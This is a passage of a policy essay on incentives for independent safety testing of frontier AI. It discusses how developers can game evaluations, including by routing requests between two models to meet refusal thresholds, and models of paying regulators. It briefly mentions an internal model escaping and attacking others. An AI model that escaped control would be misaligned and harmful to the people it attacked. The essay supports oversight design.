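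In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels never reduced total safety investment, and raised it if they were strict enough. Fines for accidents also raised it, as did subsidies aimed at the right companies. However, very strict rules could make the provider leave the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, leaves out catastrophic risks, and covers investment in safety training rather than testing. Customers will pay mainly for protection against their own losses, so a travel agency, for example, has little reason to pay more for an AI model that is less likely to help a stranger make a virus.

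Regulators could instead set standards for the businesses that adapt AI models for their own use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that a weak standard that applies only to these businesses can make the final product less safe, whereas suitable standards for both them and the developer can improve safety and performance. Tsoy didn't find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. But neither model gives regulators a good reason to exempt the developer.

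### Ways to pass a check without testing well

A developer that decides to comply may look for the cheapest way to do so. If a regulator gave credit for the number of tests, Larkfield could run 50 slightly different versions of one multiple-choice biology test. The counting rule for independent evaluations would defeat this tactic by treating all 50 as one. The risk of such gaming is a prediction, though banks have gamed their capital rules in similar ways.

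A developer could also choose tests it expects to pass. Bond issuers have done something similar with credit ratings, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research documenting the manipulation of leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI models. A developer could abuse even a fair test by retaking it until the model passes by luck. An outsider should therefore choose some of the tests, and the developer should have to report every attempt.

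*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler way to pass. Suppose a rule requires a product to refuse at least 75% of harmful requests about hacking and at least 75% of those about biology. A model that refuses 95% of the hacking requests but only 65% of the biology ones fails, as does a model with the reverse rates. But if the developer sends each request to one of the two models at random, the product refuses 80% in each category and passes. A user whose harmful biology request is refused can then repeat it until it reaches the model that is weaker on biology and gets an answer.

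Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator relying only on test results can keep out every failing developer and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing products also counts as a failure and the set of failing results includes its own boundary. A checklist of separate minimums usually doesn't meet the mixture condition. The regulator could fail every such mixture, but it would then also fail an honest developer whose single model refused 80% in both categories. An auditor with inside access can do better by testing each model separately. Their experiments covered fairness and models that rely on misleading cues, so the risk for tests of dangerous abilities is a prediction.

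If a developer knows when the auditor will visit, it can bring its tests up to date just beforehand and neglect them for the rest of the year. This too is mainly a prediction. Unannounced checks would make neglecting the tests risky. If Larkfield's tests were out of date for 60 days a year, four checks on random days would have a 51% chance of catching it at least once. A penalty of about $88 million would then be enough to make a $45 million retest worthwhile.

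Developers may also avoid tests that could bring bad news. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises research in which people avoided information that would make it harder to justify the choice they preferred. In some experiments, participants dividing money used uncertainty about the effect on the other person as an excuse to be selfish. Companies may behave differently from individuals, but Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities suggests that companies face a similar temptation. A regulator should require a test for each severe hazard and treat a missing test as a failure. Skipping a test should also leave a developer worse off than finding a danger, reporting it and fixing it.

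A regulator could make bad results harder to withhold by requiring developers to register each test before running it. An auditor could then compare the register with the computing records. Under California's AB 1405, registered auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. These records will help anyone who later investigates whether a developer or its auditor overlooked a bad result.

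A developer could also avoid retesting by calling a new model an update. The dispute over Google's Deep Think shows how this could happen, though it doesn't show that Google did it. The rule for when to retest should depend on measured changes in ability, tools or training, not on the product's name.

Minimum compliance is easier to document. Many companies' frameworks make vague promises, and Anthropic's framework for California is thinner. A company can lawfully promise little, and a cautious lawyer might recommend it, because SB 53 penalises broken promises. If the law itself set the minimum, a developer couldn't reduce its duties by promising less.

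### Why paying only for violations can fail

A government could try to raise the chance of detection by paying private regulators for every violation they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how this can fail.

In one model, AI companies must submit to oversight by private regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods, which cost 1 unit. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and others are safe only when their regulator is good.

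Bova and colleagues compared two payment schemes. Under the "bounty" scheme, the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under the "vigilant" scheme, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following on average:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
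|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. When a regulator invests in good methods, the companies start behaving safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the unit it spent. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator still wouldn't collect it. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant scheme, a good regulator earns 0.2 units for deterring the companies, while a poor one loses its payment.

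The vigilant scheme isn't completely stable either. If every company is always safe, a poor regulator earns more than a good one because it hasn't paid for good methods. Some regulators then become complacent, and unsafe companies can return. In the simulations, many but not all regulators invested in good methods.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy whatever has worked for others. Frontier AI has far fewer of both, so the exact payments have little practical use. The model also assumes that companies notice how closely their regulator is looking, which is more realistic because developers deal directly with their evaluators.

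An AI safety evaluator could have a similar contract, under which it would repay part of a fixed fee if a later check found a danger it should have caught. Auditors' pay in the Gujarat trial also depended partly on their accuracy. Somebody would have to run those later checks, and Bova and colleagues say the vigilant scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself. They also warn that regulators might not join if one missed danger could ruin their business. It would be sensible to limit the repayment for a small nonprofit.

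Governments can also create a bounty by accident. If evaluators won contracts by publicising the dangers they had found, an evaluator would look less successful as its clients became safer. Bova and colleagues add that bounties may encourage regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

### Hidden questions in a simulated market

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but may have side effects. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and the media. In the main runs, language models made the strategic decisions for the companies, the regulator and the investors. Each run lasted 40 rounds, in which the companies decided how much to spend on research, safety and their products.

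Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each company's benchmark scores and how well its model served the customers for whom the benchmark was most relevant. When all 13 benchmarks switched from public to private questions, the gap shrank on ten. On the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions, it widened in all ten runs.

The gap could widen because the hidden questions tested a slightly different mix of skills. The clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but its hidden version gave more weight to reasoning, in which the companies had invested heavily. Their scores rose even though their models had become no more useful to clinicians.

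The researchers built this difference into the hidden questions. When the public and hidden questions rewarded the same skills, the consistent pattern disappeared. They call the simulation a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market. It also leaves out the tests developers use to decide whether to release a model. Evaluators should still keep some questions hidden, but specialists should check that these measure the same abilities as the public ones.

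In one run of the simulation, reputational damage from a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later. A real company might lose less market share, especially if its customers couldn't switch easily or its rivals had similar incidents.

### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards in a model of an AI race. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Other companies can slow a reckless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or help a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff, but doing either slows their own progress.

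If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, companies will choose to work safely on their own when the risk of disaster is above 78%. When the risk is below 33%, they do better as a group by skipping the safety work. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they all worked safely, but competition pushes them to skip the safety work.

In this middle range, penalties usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards did. At lower risks, strong penalties, unlike rewards, could suppress risk-taking that benefited the group. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unclear, and that penalties may work better when it is known to be high.

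Their conclusion needs adjusting for frontier AI, because the model includes only the companies' own gains and losses. In the model, a 30% chance of disaster is worth taking for a company that is 1.5 times as fast. If the disaster were an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who had no part in the race. Bova and colleagues found that over-regulation became much less of a concern when they included large harms to outsiders. So uncertainty about the risk isn't a good reason to rely on rewards alone for hazards that could kill many people.

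One reward is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues describe a version that reduces or waives the penalty if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. They exclude certain serious or bad-faith violations.

The discount needed to get a developer to confess depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose Larkfield discovers after a release that it has broken a duty to retest, and the full penalty is $600 million. If it has a 30% chance of getting caught, staying silent costs it $180 million on average, so it will confess if the reduced penalty is below that, which means a discount of more than 70%. If the chance is 5%, silence costs only $30 million on average, and the discount would have to be more than 95%.

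But a discount that large would make it profitable to break the rule deliberately. Larkfield could skip the $45 million retest, release the model, then confess, pay just under $30 million and run the $5 million tests late, saving at least $10 million. A safe harbour should therefore exclude deliberate violations and make the company give up any profit from releasing early. It also works better when auditors have a good chance of finding the violation.

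*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a broader safe harbour, which would protect companies in a private oversight scheme from civil lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. It wouldn't cover duties set by statute, or harm from a company's own use of a model, such as an internal model that escapes and attacks others. It could also be limited to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

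Full protection from liability would encourage companies to join, but it would also weaken their financial reason to test for misuse, including help with hacking and biological weapons. The proposal's alternative, a rebuttable presumption, seems better. A court would start by assuming that the company wasn't liable, but victims could try to prove otherwise. Evidence that the company had relied on an out-of-date test could help them.

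California already offers a milder legal benefit under SB 813, which allows a voluntary audit to be used as evidence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state's new laws are meant to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. But developers can still decline an audit, so California relies on incentives to get them to accept one. This may change, as Mondaq notes that an order from Governor Newsom raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies.

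Governments could also favor developers with up-to-date independent tests when awarding contracts. If a contract would bring Larkfield $300 million in profit, and such tests raised its chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the tests would be worth $60 million to Larkfield on average, more than the $45 million cost of retesting. Governments should favor developers that test thoroughly and fix the problems they find, because favoring those with the most reassuring scores would encourage developers to choose easy tests. A developer that doesn't want government contracts would have no reason to respond to this incentive.

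Faster approval could be just as valuable where a regulator reviews models before release. Shortening the review by two weeks would save Larkfield $40 million. But the main laws on frontier AI don't generally require such approval, so there is little review time to shorten. If a government did introduce it, models from developers with good records should be reviewed sooner but no less thoroughly.

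### The burden on small developers

The same tests are a much heavier burden for a small company. Testing that costs $5 million equals 0.025% of a $20 billion turnover but 10% of a $50 million one. Delay usually costs a small company less, because it has less revenue to lose. If a two-week delay cost the smaller developer $2 million, the tests would account for $5 million of its $7 million total cost.

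Large developers therefore benefit most from evaluators who can start promptly, while small ones need cheaper tests. A government could pay for some of the small developers' tests or let them use its own for free. In Tsoy's model, subsidies can raise both safety investment and profits, though someone has to fund them.

It makes more sense to exempt models that quick tests show to be far below any dangerous level than to exempt every small company. Exempting every small company would be simpler, but a small team can make a powerful open model dangerous by modifying it. If the exemption depended on the model, a small company with a weak one would spend very little, while one with a dangerous model would still have to test it properly.

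Large developers may also support strict rules partly because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Regulators can make this less likely by specifying what a test must establish, without requiring developers to use a particular expensive supplier.

### Competition between countries

A government may not want to delay its own developers while foreign rivals release models without testing them, but a two-week delay sets a developer back fairly little. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, two weeks of progress lengthens those tasks by about 8%. The delays also needn't add up over several releases, because most of the developer's staff can work on the next model while evaluators test the current one. A danger that took months to fix would set the developer back further, but it would also be a stronger reason to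 wait.

Rules that apply to every model sold in a country don't favour foreign companies in that market. The European Union's rules cover American developers that sell there as well as European ones. A developer could respond by releasing its model later in Europe or not at all. European customers would then have to wait for the model or go without it, but Europeans could still be victims of an attack that someone elsewhere used it to plan.

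International agreement would reduce this problem, but Han and colleagues point out that treaties on climate, timber and fisheries have been hard to monitor and enforce because countries guard their sovereignty. Countries could take the smaller step of recognising some of each other's evaluations. If two countries each required two independent evaluations of a severe hazard, a developer selling in both might have to pay for four. If each country accepted one of the other's evaluations, two would be enough.
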